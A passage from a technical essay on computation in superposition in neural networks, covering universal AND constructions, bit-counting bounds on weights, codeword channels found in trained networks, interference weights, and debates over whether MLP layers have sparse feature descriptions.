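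$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23),$$

which is 0 when $x$ is below 1/3 and 1 when $x$ is above 2/3. Four stairs cover the range from −2 to 2, so each unit takes eight ReLU neurons, a constant factor that the theory ignores.

With perfect readings, the total at each unit would be a whole number, the sum of the signs of its active features. Errors in the readings shift this total. Each unit belongs to about $m/\sqrt{sd}$ codewords, and each of those features contributes an error of up to ε with a random sign, so the total shift is about

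$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{m/\sqrt{sd}}.$$

If the shift is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. For fixed $s$, this gives the limit on ε mentioned earlier, about $d^{1/4}/m^{1/2}$.

After rounding, the units hold the exact sum of the active codewords, except at rare units where three or more active features coincide. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over its codeword, accounting for signs. The only remaining error comes from overlaps between codewords and is about $\sqrt{s/d}$, up to logarithms. It does not depend on the size of the incoming errors, provided they were below the limit. Rounding therefore resets the error to a fixed level, and it can be repeated after every AND layer.

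Hänni and colleagues use this to build deep circuits. For a circuit with $L$ rounds of $m$ two-input gates each, their theorem gives a network with $2L$ layers and a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, up to logarithmic factors. A network of width $d$ can therefore carry about $d^{3/2}$ features when $s$ is fixed. For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The depth $L$ can be any fixed power of $m$, because the chance of failure at each layer shrinks faster than every power of $1/m$, so the total over all layers stays negligible.

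The theorem requires that at most $s$ gates be true in every round, not just at the input. A circuit that stores the negation of a rare feature as a separate feature breaks or nearly breaks this condition, because the negation is nearly always true. Each round also computes only about $m$ gates, not all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

The correction starts to help only when $d$ is large. Roughly, if $s = 4$ and the noise at a unit must stay below 1/3 at three standard deviations, the layer can halve typical errors for more than $d$ features only if $d$ is above about 400,000, and cut them tenfold only if $d$ is above about 260 million. A different design might do better. Hänni and colleagues cite weak signs of error correction in the small language model GPT-2, but their theorem is not evidence that real networks contain this particular layer.

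### Counting the bits in the weights

The $d^{3/2}$ limit applies to one construction, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit that holds for every construction, by counting how many different tasks a network's weights can distinguish.

Fix the architecture, so that only the weights change from task to task. A task is an ordered list of $m'$ different pairs of features, and the network must output the ANDs of those pairs in that order. Two different lists define two different functions, so they need different weights. If the weights hold $B$ bits in total, they have $2^B$ possible settings. With $P = m(m-1)/2$ for the number of available pairs, the network can handle every list only if

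$$2^B \;\geq\; \binom{P}{m'}\, m'!\,.$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the pairs, and the second is the number of ways to order them. The logarithm of $m'!$ is already about $m'\log m'$, so the weights must hold at least that many bits, up to a constant factor.

For example, take $m = 10{,}000$ features and $m' = 1{,}000{,}000$ ANDs. There are 49,995,000 pairs to choose from, and the formula gives about 25.6 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, this is 3.2 million weights, or one square layer about 1,790 neurons wide. The choice of pairs and the order contribute separately:

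| What the weights must specify | Bits | Weights at 8 bits each | Width of one square layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| which pairs, and their order | 25.6 million | 3.2 million | 1,790 |
| the order alone | 18.5 million | 2.3 million | 1,520 |
| which pairs alone | 7.1 million | 0.9 million | 940 |

The argument holds for any activation function and any number of layers, whether or not the inputs are in superposition. It does require weights of limited precision, because a single weight with unlimited precision could store any number of bits. The weights can be spread over several layers, but the widths in the table are for a network with all its weights in one square matrix.

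A square layer has $d^2$ weights, so with a constant number of bits per weight it needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. This means $d$ neurons can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ chosen functions, whereas the number of features that $d$ dimensions can store grows exponentially with $d$. Adler and Shavit also point out that the bound limits model compression. Storing weights with fewer bits, deleting weights or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one cannot reduce the total number of bits below the bound without losing some of the tasks.

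The weights also need about $m\log m$ bits when a layer only rearranges $m$ stored features, moving each feature to the direction that another one had, because there are $m!$ possible rearrangements. This task is linear, so the requirement has little to do with ANDs as such.

If later layers can adapt to any order of outputs, the network may only need to compute the right set of ANDs, and the last row of the table applies. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds may overstate the number of bits needed when order is irrelevant. Their bound for unordered outputs is about $m'\log_2(P/m')$ bits, which is still substantial in the example but falls to zero when the list contains every pair.

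### What happens when the network may make mistakes

Trained networks make errors, so a careless version of the bound would fail for them. In the example, only 2% of all pairs are on the list. If we tested the network on every input with exactly two features on, it could always answer "all false" and be right on 98% of inputs without storing anything about the list.

Adler and Shavit avoid this by fixing a set of $m'$ pairs and testing the network on one input per pair, with only that pair switched on. Exactly one AND is true on each input, and the tasks differ only in the order of the outputs. As in an error-correcting code, they select a collection of orders in which any two disagree on more than twice the fraction of inputs that the network may get wrong. The network's answers are then closer to the correct order than to any other in the collection, so the answers alone are enough to work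 out which task the weights encode.

With $m'$ outputs and an error rate $e$ below one half, the collection has at least $((1-2e)m')!$ members. For a million ANDs and an error rate of 10%, this requires about 14.5 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for the order alone when no errors are allowed. Tolerating errors reduces the number of bits needed, but for any fixed error rate below one half, that number still grows as $m'\log m'$.

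The result applies to almost all tasks in a family, but not to every one. For example, the list "each feature AND the next one" has a very short description, and a special architecture could compute it with few stored bits. A trained language model implements only one function, so the bound concerns what its architecture could express under different training. Adler and Shavit suggest that the result might be extended by shuffling the $r$ words of a training text in different ways and training a model on each version. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced sufficiently different functions, which they do not prove, the weights would need about $r\log r$ bits.

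### Why universal AND escapes the bound

For fixed $s$ and ε, the U-AND layer makes about $m^2/2$ ANDs readable with a width that grows only as a power of $\log m$. The counting bound requires a width of about $m$ for that many ANDs when their order matters. U-AND can be narrower without violating the bound because it is a single fixed function, and specifying one task takes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. It always includes every pair and puts the results in no particular order, so the weights store no choice of pairs or order. In the random version of the layer, one can draw the weights before knowing which ANDs anyone will want.

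The information about particular ANDs is in the read-off vectors, which aren't counted in the width of the U-AND layer. If a later layer uses a million chosen ANDs from 10,000 features, and each must go to a particular place, the weights that select them, not the U-AND layer, must hold the 25.6 million bits. A layer can therefore make far more functions readable than the rest of a network of similar size could separately select and use.

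Adler and Shavit explain the difference from the earlier forum version of U-AND in another way. In that version, they say, only the neurons are in superposition, while each input and output has its own place. The two explanations are compatible because giving every output its own place requires a large output matrix, and there is ample room for the bits once we count that matrix.

### A channel for each output

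Adler and Shavit also build a network that nearly reaches their bound. It computes any chosen set of $m'$ ANDs with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. The basic version allows at most two input features to be on at once.

The weights give each output a computational channel, which is a random codeword of neurons assigned to computing that AND. Channels may overlap. The computation for the output "$k$ AND $\ell$" runs as follows.

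1. The layer estimates each feature from the stored vector by averaging over the feature's own codeword.
2. It sends both $k$ and $\ell$ to every neuron in the output's channel, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. Apart from interference, those neurons have activation 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise.
3. It averages the activations over the channel, which gives the AND, and writes the result into a new codeword for the next layer.

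In these steps, lists with $m$ or $m'$ entries appear only between two linear operations. The designer can multiply the matrices in advance, so the running network contains only $d \times d$ matrices.

In U-AND, by contrast, the neurons that receive a feature do not depend on how later layers use it, and two features share neurons only by chance. Output channels give each pair on the list shared neurons by design. The input weights therefore encode which pairs were chosen, which is the information the counting bound requires. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same kind of channel in small networks trained normally.

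The method has trouble with features that take part in many ANDs. Such a feature connects to the neurons of all its channels, and two busy features meet in many neurons by accident. If each takes part in $m'^{1/4}$ outputs, each connects to about $m'^{1/4}\log m'$ neurons. The number of accidental meetings is then about

$$\frac{(m'^{1/4}\log m')^2}{\sqrt{m'}\log m'} = \log m',$$

which later averaging can absorb. Much beyond that, the noise becomes too large. For a million outputs, $m'^{1/4}$ is about 32. With 100,000 input features, each takes part in 20 ANDs on average, and output channels suit a typical feature. With 10,000 features, as in the counting example, the average is 200, and they do not.

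For busy features, Adler and Shavit return to the random input sets of U-AND. There cannot be many such features, since $m'$ ANDs have only $2m'$ inputs in total, so the network has room to give each one a larger set of neurons. ANDs that combine a busy feature with a quiet one need a mixture of both methods. For features that take part in more than $\sqrt{m'}$ outputs, an extra neuron detects when two of them are on together. A large negative weight then switches off the part of the network that handles mixed pairs, because its outputs would otherwise be mostly noise. Another part of the network computes the AND of the two busy features.

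Between stages, the network cleans its values with two layers of ReLUs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14), \qquad x_{\text{clean}} = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2y).$$

Any value below 1/4 becomes exactly 0, and any value above 3/4 becomes exactly 1. The random draw of codewords can still fail, but the designer can test every pair of inputs and draw again if any answer is wrong. A network that passes this test makes no errors on inputs with up to two features on, so the designer can chain any number of these networks.

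For a million ANDs, $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ is about 14,000 neurons if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural. This is roughly eight times the 1,790 from the counting bound, but far below the million needed with one neuron per AND. The construction improves on the $m^{2/3}$ of Hänni and colleagues, but its width grows faster with the number of active features. Allowing $s$ active features multiplies the width by about $s\,2^s\log m$, while the earlier network's width grows only as $s^2$. At $s = 10$, ignoring the logarithm and all constants, the factor is 10,240 for the newer construction and 100 for the earlier one.

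The proofs appear to need the assumption that inputs are sparse. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with the observation that a single layer that computed chosen ANDs with even slight superposition on all inputs, sparse or not, would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The conjecture, which is widely assumed in complexity theory, is roughly that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large collection of 0/1 vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

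### From logic gates to small networks

Networks presumably compute more than logic gates. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended computation in superposition from gates to small networks, each with its own task. They claim that if there are $T$ small networks with $n$ parameters each, and at most $s$ of them receive a nonzero input at once, one large network can do the work of all of them with about $sTn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

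The number of tasks then grows with the number of parameters in the large network, not with the number of neurons. For example, suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and passes a vector of 10 numbers from layer to layer, while the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and passes a vector of 1,000 numbers. If the small networks don't share neurons, 100 of them fit. The large network has 10,000 times as many parameters as a small one, so with five small networks active at once, the scaling suggests that about 2,000 fit, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

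The construction places the vector of each small network in a random subspace of the large network's vector space. It also copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one and averages the copies. Two small networks that are active together may share a neuron, which then gives the wrong value to at least one of them, but they are unlikely to share most of the copies, so the average stays close to the right value. Overlap between the subspaces also causes error, because an active network's signal leaks slightly into the others.

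This is harder to control than with logic gates. A layer can round a yes/no value that has drifted, but it can't restore a general activation this way, because the correct value could have been 0.7 or 0.8. The construction assumes that each small network tolerates some noise. In a comment on the post, a reader who checked the calculation agreed with the noise estimate for one layer but found that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. The reader also reported that a different way of embedding the small networks seemed to work.

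In August 2025, Bushnaq and Mendel added a note to the post saying that some of its mathematics was wrong, and linked to a corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They say the correction changes the high-level conclusions very little. The original error formulas therefore can't be relied on to calculate how wide the large network must be, and the example above shows only the claimed scaling. The limit on how many small networks the large one can hold is more certain because it comes from a counting argument. If the small networks are unrelated and each takes a certain number of bits to specify, the large network's parameters must hold at least the total number of bits. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that a network can have more features than its activations have dimensions, but cannot perform more distinct operations than it has parameters.

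### Few errors on average, or none at all

All of these widths leave out constants, and often logarithms. The constants are known for the narrower problem that Li and colleagues study, in which threshold units read every pairwise AND from one stored vector. With the threshold at the midpoint, the vector needs $16\,s\log m$ dimensions to bring the expected number of errors to zero, but only $8\,s\log m$ to make any error unlikely. Both of these widths measure only how compactly a network can store the inputs, and reading all pairs also takes $m(m-1)/2$ threshold units.

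The factor of two comes from the clustering of errors in gates that share a feature. Each reading of a single feature has a random error of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. For a pair with one feature on, a false alarm at the midpoint threshold requires a combined error of 1/2. There are about $sm$ such pairs, each with a false alarm probability of about $e^{-d/(16s)}$. When $\log s$ is negligible, the expected number of false alarms tends to zero once $d$ exceeds $16\,s\log m$.

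Every feature is read correctly if the worst pair has an error below 1/2. The highest reading among $m$ inactive features is about $\sqrt{2s\log m/d}$. The $s$ active features are too few for one of them to be off by a comparable amount on a typical draw, so the worst pair's error is also about $\sqrt{2s\log m/d}$. This is below 1/2 once $d$ exceeds $8\,s\log m$.

Between the two widths, the average number of errors comes mostly from a rare event. At $d = 12\,s\log m$, the chance that an active feature reads 1/4 too high is about $m^{-3/8}$. When this happens, about $m^{5/8}$ inactive features also read at least 1/4 too high, and each forms a false AND with the active one. So the average number of errors grows as $m^{1/4}$, even though the chance of any error tends to zero. With the threshold near 2, the allowed error is 1 instead of 1/2, so both widths fall by a factor of four, to $4\,s\log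 m$ and $2\,s\log m$.

If the gates share no features, one bad reading can spoil only one gate, and Li and colleagues show that the two standards then require the same resources. This can still hold when the gates share some features. For example, when each active feature has its own separate group of inactive partners, one standard requires fewer resources than the other only if each group has more than $s$ members.

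At realistic sizes, the gap for all pairs may be much smaller than a factor of two, because $\log s$ is not negligible. For a million features with 20 active, the simplified formulas and the full first-order formulas of Li and colleagues give the following numbers of dimensions.

| Requirement | Threshold | Simplified formula | Full first-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected errors tend to 0 | midpoint | 4,420 | 5,380 |
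| chance of any error tends to 0 | midpoint | 2,210 | 4,750 |
| expected errors tend to 0 | best position | 1,110 | 3,430 |
| chance of any error tends to 0 | best position | 550 | 3,180 |

With 20 active features, the worst active reading is nearly half as extreme as the worst inactive one, so it is not negligible for the network. According to the full formulas, ruling out all errors requires only 7% to 12% fewer dimensions than keeping their expected number near zero, and moving the threshold reduces the number of dimensions needed by about a third.

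## The view that an MLP is a compressed copy of a larger sparse network

The constructions of Hänni et al. and of Adler and Shavit start from a circuit with one unit per function and compress it into a narrower network. Many researchers think training does something similar. If Elhage et al. are right that trained networks noisily simulate larger, sparser ones, then an MLP layer has a counterpart in the larger network, and that counterpart is the layer's sparse feature-level description.

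The inference runs as follows:

1. A network can lower its training loss by computing more functions than it has neurons, and few of those functions matter on any one input.
2. Under these conditions, shared neurons give nearly the same outputs as separate neurons would, at a fraction of the width.
3. The remaining difference is interference, which makes the outputs worse. Training puts up with it but does not select for it.
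4. A description that leaves interference out therefore keeps everything the network learned to do.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively used a matching definition of a feature, roughly a property to which a sufficiently large model would devote a neuron. This definition partly assumes the conclusion, because it identifies features by means of the larger network whose existence is in question. A hand-built layer avoids this problem because its designer started with the circuit. For a trained layer, somebody has to find the circuit, and the random layers that make every AND readable show that a layer can look as if it compresses a circuit when nobody put one there.

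### What to look for in practice

Hänni and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from their constructions for people who train sparse dictionaries. The first is to make the number of latents grow as $d^2$, because they expect networks to compute with about as many features as the counting bound allows. For $d = 4{,}096$ that means about 17 million latents. Early dictionaries had fewer than $d^2$. The advice is based on the theoretical bound, which their own deep networks don't reach. Those networks carry only about $d^{3/2}$ features, or 262,144 at the same width.

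*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) encouraged supporters of this view. It describes SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic did not publish the model's width, so outsiders cannot compare these sizes with $d^2$. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens (words or word fragments), which leaves roughly 12 million in use. The 4-million-latent SAE had about 2.7 million in use, so an SAE about eight times larger had a little over four times as many working latents. The researchers found many interpretable latents but wrote that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether the latents captured the model's computations.

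The second piece of advice concerns the activation function. If features are ε-linearly represented, the reading for an absent feature can be slightly above or slightly below zero. A plain ReLU removes only the negative errors. A ReLU with a negative bias removes both but also shrinks the readings of features that are present. Hänni and colleagues suggest a function that sets small values of either sign to zero and leaves the rest alone:

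$$\mathrm{NF}_\varepsilon(x) = \begin{cases} x & |x| > \varepsilon \\ 0 & |x| \le \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.1, the three options treat typical readings like this:

| Reading | Correct value | ReLU | ReLU with bias −0.1 | $\mathrm{NF}_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-sided version, which also sets all negative values to zero, serves the same purpose for yes/no features. Hänni and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that SAEs with this function outperform ReLU SAEs. That fits their theory, but the function also doesn't shrink its outputs, which could help for other reasons.

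In their constructions each feature occupies many neurons, so they predict that networks that rely heavily on superposition will have few sparse features confined to one or a handful of neurons.

### Finding a code in a trained weight matrix

None of this shows that training produces such codes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and tried to recover the formulas from the weights, without looking at activations or training a dictionary. They looked for the output channels of Adler and Shavit's construction, in which all the inputs to one function connect to the same codeword of neurons.

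Their first network has 16 yes/no inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The formula divides the inputs into eight pairs, and the network must answer "true" if both members of any pair are on. The raw weight matrix looks like noise, but three steps bring out a pattern:

1. Reorder the columns so that the two inputs of each pair are side by side.
2. Keep only the neurons with a positive weight to the output, whose activity counts as evidence for "true".
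3. Compare the two columns of each pair. They are now almost identical, and the neurons where both are positive form the codeword for that AND.

For example, inputs 3 and 11 share the codeword {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, and inputs 9 and 13 share {0, 6, 8, 14}. The neurons in these codewords have negative biases, so each computes a soft AND, with a learned threshold instead of exactly −1.

Neuron 4 belongs to four codewords, and it responds about as strongly to inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, as to the pair 3 and 11. The rest of the network resolves the ambiguity. Inputs 3 and 11 share six positive neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 3 also pushes the answer towards "false" when inputs 3 and 4 are on, because it has positive weights from both and a negative weight to the output. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

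Reordering the columns requires knowing the formula, but Adler and colleagues found a way to recover the pairs without it. They took the absolute value of every first-layer weight and matched each column with the one it correlated with most. This works because paired columns have similar weights in the positive neurons and tend to have opposite weights in the negative neurons, so their magnitudes are similar in both. They tested ten random formulas at each of several network sizes, and the method recovered nearly all the pairs whenever a network had enough training data to generalise well.

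These results support the last step of the argument better than the first. Eight ANDs would fit in 16 neurons with one neuron each and no interference, yet training still spread them over shared neurons. Adler and colleagues suspect that this happens because overlapping solutions vastly outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find one. If they are right, saving space is not the only reason networks share neurons. The view is compatible with this explanation, since it requires that the sharing be reversible, whatever its cause.

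### Other tasks, and what the codes leave out

The same kind of code appeared on other tasks. When a clause of the formula required an input to be off, the codeword's neurons had a negative weight for that input. When the task was to OR all the inputs, the average bias of the positive neurons was close to zero, compared with −0.61 for ANDs, as expected if the bias sets the threshold. For the formula "at least one member of every pair is on", the network learned the equivalent rule "no pair is entirely off". It had a codeword for each pair to detect when both inputs were off, and its output weights were negative. The researchers had expected the first layer to compute the ORs.

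The most demanding task was a one-dimensional version of image recognition. The input was a row of 128 bits with six ones close together, and a network of 128 neurons had to detect whether four ones were consecutive. Each of the 125 possible positions of the four ones had its own codeword, with about 13 neurons on average, even though the training labels never indicated the position.

Adler and colleagues then built a decoder from these codewords. It reads the activations of the positive neurons and reports a run of four wherever a whole codeword is active. Over 50 training runs, the results were:

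| | False alarms | Misses | Exact positions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.71% | 1.65% | not part of its task |
| Decoder based on codewords | 6.82% | 7.66% | 82.63% |

The codewords clearly carry information that the network uses. But the decoder makes about six times as many errors as the network on the yes/no question, so the codewords don't fully explain how the network answers it. The decoder ignores the negative neurons, which can matter a lot. In another experiment, where a network learned four clauses, the positive codewords had settled by the second pass through the data, when the reported training error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after the negative neurons had developed their own pattern.

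### When the codewords run out

To see how accuracy depends on the code, Adler and colleagues trained networks with $m = 32$ inputs on formulas with up to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. The false examples were hard because three of a clause's four inputs were on. In networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons, errors began to accumulate when the number of clauses $m'$ reached about the number of neurons $d$.

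They explain this by counting the room for codewords. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half the input weights of those neurons are positive, which leaves roughly $dm/4$ positive weights. A neuron needs four of them to belong to one clause's codeword. If no weight serves two clauses, the average codeword has at most

$$\frac{dm}{16\,m'}$$

neurons. With $m = 32$, this falls to 2 when $m' = d$. The measured codewords shrink to between 1.5 and 2 neurons at the point where errors begin, and the error also tracks the number of clauses that have no codeword neuron at all. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no "plan B" once codewords no longer fit.

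The formula gives a rough estimate, not a strict limit, because one weight can serve several clauses. For 32 neurons and 64 clauses, it predicts an average of one neuron per codeword. Random signs would also give one, since each of the 16 positive neurons has a 1-in-16 chance of having four positive weights, so agreement at that end of the range is weak evidence of coding. The evidence is better when there are few clauses. With 64 neurons and four clauses, the average codeword had 14 neurons, while evenly random signs would give two.

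A larger gap is that these networks hardly compute in superposition. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that errors begin at about the point where functions outnumber neurons. Networks with several outputs did no better. With 32 neurons, accuracy was 97.3% for 16 clauses over two outputs and 95.1% for 24 clauses over three, and the error rate rose to about a third for 32 clauses over four. The estimate suggests that more inputs would leave room for more clauses than neurons, but these experiments kept $m$ at 32. Adler and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that networks trained on two-input clauses can handle many more clauses.

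### From small networks to language models

In a language model, an MLP layer receives features that are already in superposition, so no column of its weight matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to a single feature. Adler and colleagues propose that $W_{\text{in}} \approx CD$, where $D$ decodes the incoming vector into separate features and $C$ maps each feature to the codewords of the functions that use it. They tested this by first passing the inputs of the eight-pair task through a fixed mixing matrix. The learned weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix made the codewords visible again.

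That test worked because the researchers knew the mixing matrix. In deeper layers they would have to infer it, which they describe as an open problem. One option they suggest is to take it from an SAE's decoder. Reading codes from the weights would then depend on the SAE's dictionary being right, so the method would supplement SAEs rather than replace them.

By 2026 researchers had other ways to read the weights of language models. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses weights to find the tokens that activate a latent in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models. This works best for latents tied to particular tokens. The middle layers of Gemma and Llama have fewer of these latents, and the descriptions of them are worse. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) predicts the effects of SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B from their direct interactions with the model's weights, then checks the predictions by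 removing components. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of individual neurons into "vocabulary channels", each described by a group of related tokens. These methods start from dictionary latents or single neurons, so they do not test whether several neurons form a codeword for a function.

### Whether interference is only noise

One objection is that interference is part of what the network computes. It changes the outputs, and training adjusted every weight while it was present, so some of it may be useful. The most direct reply is from Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They look at the effective weight between two features, now often called a virtual weight, which is found by multiplying together all the matrices between them. It measures how strongly one feature drives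 the other. When features share dimensions, even unrelated features have nonzero virtual weights.

The code that stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$ shows how this happens. Its virtual weights are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

for a network with a dimension for each feature. The two entries of −1 are interference weights. They cause the code's only error, which occurs when both features are present, and setting them to zero would remove it. But the network has only one dimension, so it cannot change those entries without changing the others.

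Olah and colleagues give two general definitions of interference weights. The first is the difference between the observed virtual weights and the ideal weights of the larger network. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, and as real if removing it raises the loss. In reply to the objection, they say that interference weights are "essentially noise" and would go away if one could expand the network and continue training it. They add in a footnote that when features are imperfectly separated, training can slightly favor keeping some interference in the expanded network, and that further training might also create new features or add connections that the small network never had room for.

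The second definition makes part of the reply true by stipulation. If a cross-connection between two apparently unrelated features lowers the loss, it counts as a real weight, so interference can never be useful. The objection then becomes an empirical question about how many real weights are left and whether they look like a simple circuit.

This view also omits how the network cancels interference. The negative neurons in the networks of Adler and colleagues partly offset false signals from overlapping codewords, and a larger network with a neuron for each AND would have no overlaps to offset. A description of that larger network therefore gives the right rules but omits steps that the actual network needs. The omission may not matter for understanding what the network has learned, but it matters for predicting its failures, because interference is a suspected cause of adversarial examples,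 inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment work can mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

### Separating real weights from interference

In the simplest toy model of Olah and colleagues, 100 features share 20 dimensions and the network only has to reproduce them. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, 128 features share 16 dimensions and the network imitates a more complicated circuit. Real and interference weights overlap in size in this version, so discarding small weights does not separate the two kinds.

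Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss would show which weights are real, but a dictionary with ten million latents has $10^{14}$ pairs of latents to check. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. Some of these looked promising in the toy model for retaining the weights that matter most to the loss.

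They also point out that there may be no simple way to reverse the compression. Suppose a network must double each of two features stored in opposite directions on one line. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding up the larger network's weights, one of 2 for each feature, would give 4. Methods for recovering a sparse signal from a compressed one usually assume that the compressed version is a sum, which is not true in this case.

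A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) was a study of interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection only does harm. Because it links tokens directly, the transcoder cannot have introduced it.

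Turner and colleagues then removed the weights with the least effect on the outputs. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's training loss was 3.33 nats. The great majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful. So far, these results match what the compressed-copy view predicts.

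But the remaining weights did not form a small circuit. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights had a positive average effect, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit requires 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% requires about 45 million.

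Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units is at fault, since the same network can look dense in one set of features and sparse in another, and some of their transcoder's latents respond to several unrelated things. They may be right, but then no failure with a particular dictionary could refute the view, because a better dictionary might always exist. They would count it as success to find a set of features in which almost all virtual weights can be discarded and the remaining helpful ones are few enough to read.

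## The view that some MLP computation has no sparse feature description

Turner, Wu and Batson blamed their choice of features for the lack of a small circuit, but perhaps there is no better choice and the layer has no short description. The general argument for this view goes as follows:

1. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes part in very many functions, and each function uses many neurons.
2. The layer's activations do not single out a small set of these functions as the ones the layer computes.
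3. The sharing of neurons changes the layer's outputs.
4. Any short list of features and rules therefore leaves out part of what the layer does.

The first premise is a theorem about hand-built and random layers, and a conjecture about trained ones. In the U-AND example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron contributes to about 1,250 ANDs. The evidence for language models is less direct. Dunefsky and colleagues write that interpretable features, such as SAE latents, typically combine "extremely many neurons". But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, and traces circuits through individual neurons.

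Both can be right, because a circuit for one task can involve few neurons even when many tasks share every neuron. In the same U-AND example, an input with three features on activates only about 72 neurons. Arora and colleagues' finding is more of a problem for the conclusion. If a few neurons account for each behaviour, a list of those neurons is already a sparse description, though perhaps not in terms a person could name.

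The second premise is provable if "activations" means the activations alone, but it can be false if we also consider the weights applied to them.

The third premise is too weak to support the conclusion. In the network that Adler and Shavit built by hand, many ANDs share each neuron, but the cleaning layers remove the interference. The list of chosen ANDs therefore gives the right output on every allowed input. The argument needs the stronger premise that the effects of sharing reach the outputs and are too large or too systematic to treat as noise.

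That stronger premise is a conjecture for trained language models. The errors of Adler and colleagues' codeword decoder are some evidence for it, though the decoder ignored the negative neurons. There is also evidence against it, since Turner and colleagues could remove most of the virtual weights in their model with very little loss of performance.

### Three claims about missing descriptions

Even if the argument works, its conclusion can mean different things. The strongest reading is that no sparse description exists. This is literally false for any finite set of inputs, because we can write a separate rule for each input, so that exactly one rule applies at a time. The claim is only interesting if it is limited to faithful descriptions. Proving that no faithful sparse description exists would mean ruling out every possible set of features, which is much harder than showing that one method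 fails.

It is easier to argue that a sparse description exists but is too long to use. A counting argument can support this, because a list of unrelated facts can only be compressed so far.

The most modest claim is that a usable description exists but current methods miss it. A toy model with a known answer is enough to show that this can happen. For example, Olah's transcoder learned a special rule for one repeated input. Someone who accepts only this claim should work on better methods, whereas someone who thinks no faithful description exists should stop looking for lists of features. Much of the sceptics' evidence supports only the two weaker claims.

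### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) defend a version of the second premise. They criticize methods that break up one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, the inspection of single neurons, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

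They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations explain statistical patterns in the activations, and one could define them as the features that describe the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the ones its computations use, and one could define them as the features that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. They worry that the methods find features of the activations, which researchers then mistake for features of the model.

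Suppose a model computes some function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and every data point lies on a complicated curve. If the model treats the two inputs as unrelated, the curve plays no part in the computation. The curve still shows up in the activations, because they are transformations of the inputs. Real data contain far more such relations than a finite model can use, so explaining the activations completely could be harder than explaining the model.

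A method can also find the right structure but divide it up wrongly. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activations that lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might assign each latent to a short segment of the curve, while the model uses 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely along a few important stretches. Only the later layers show which stretches are important.

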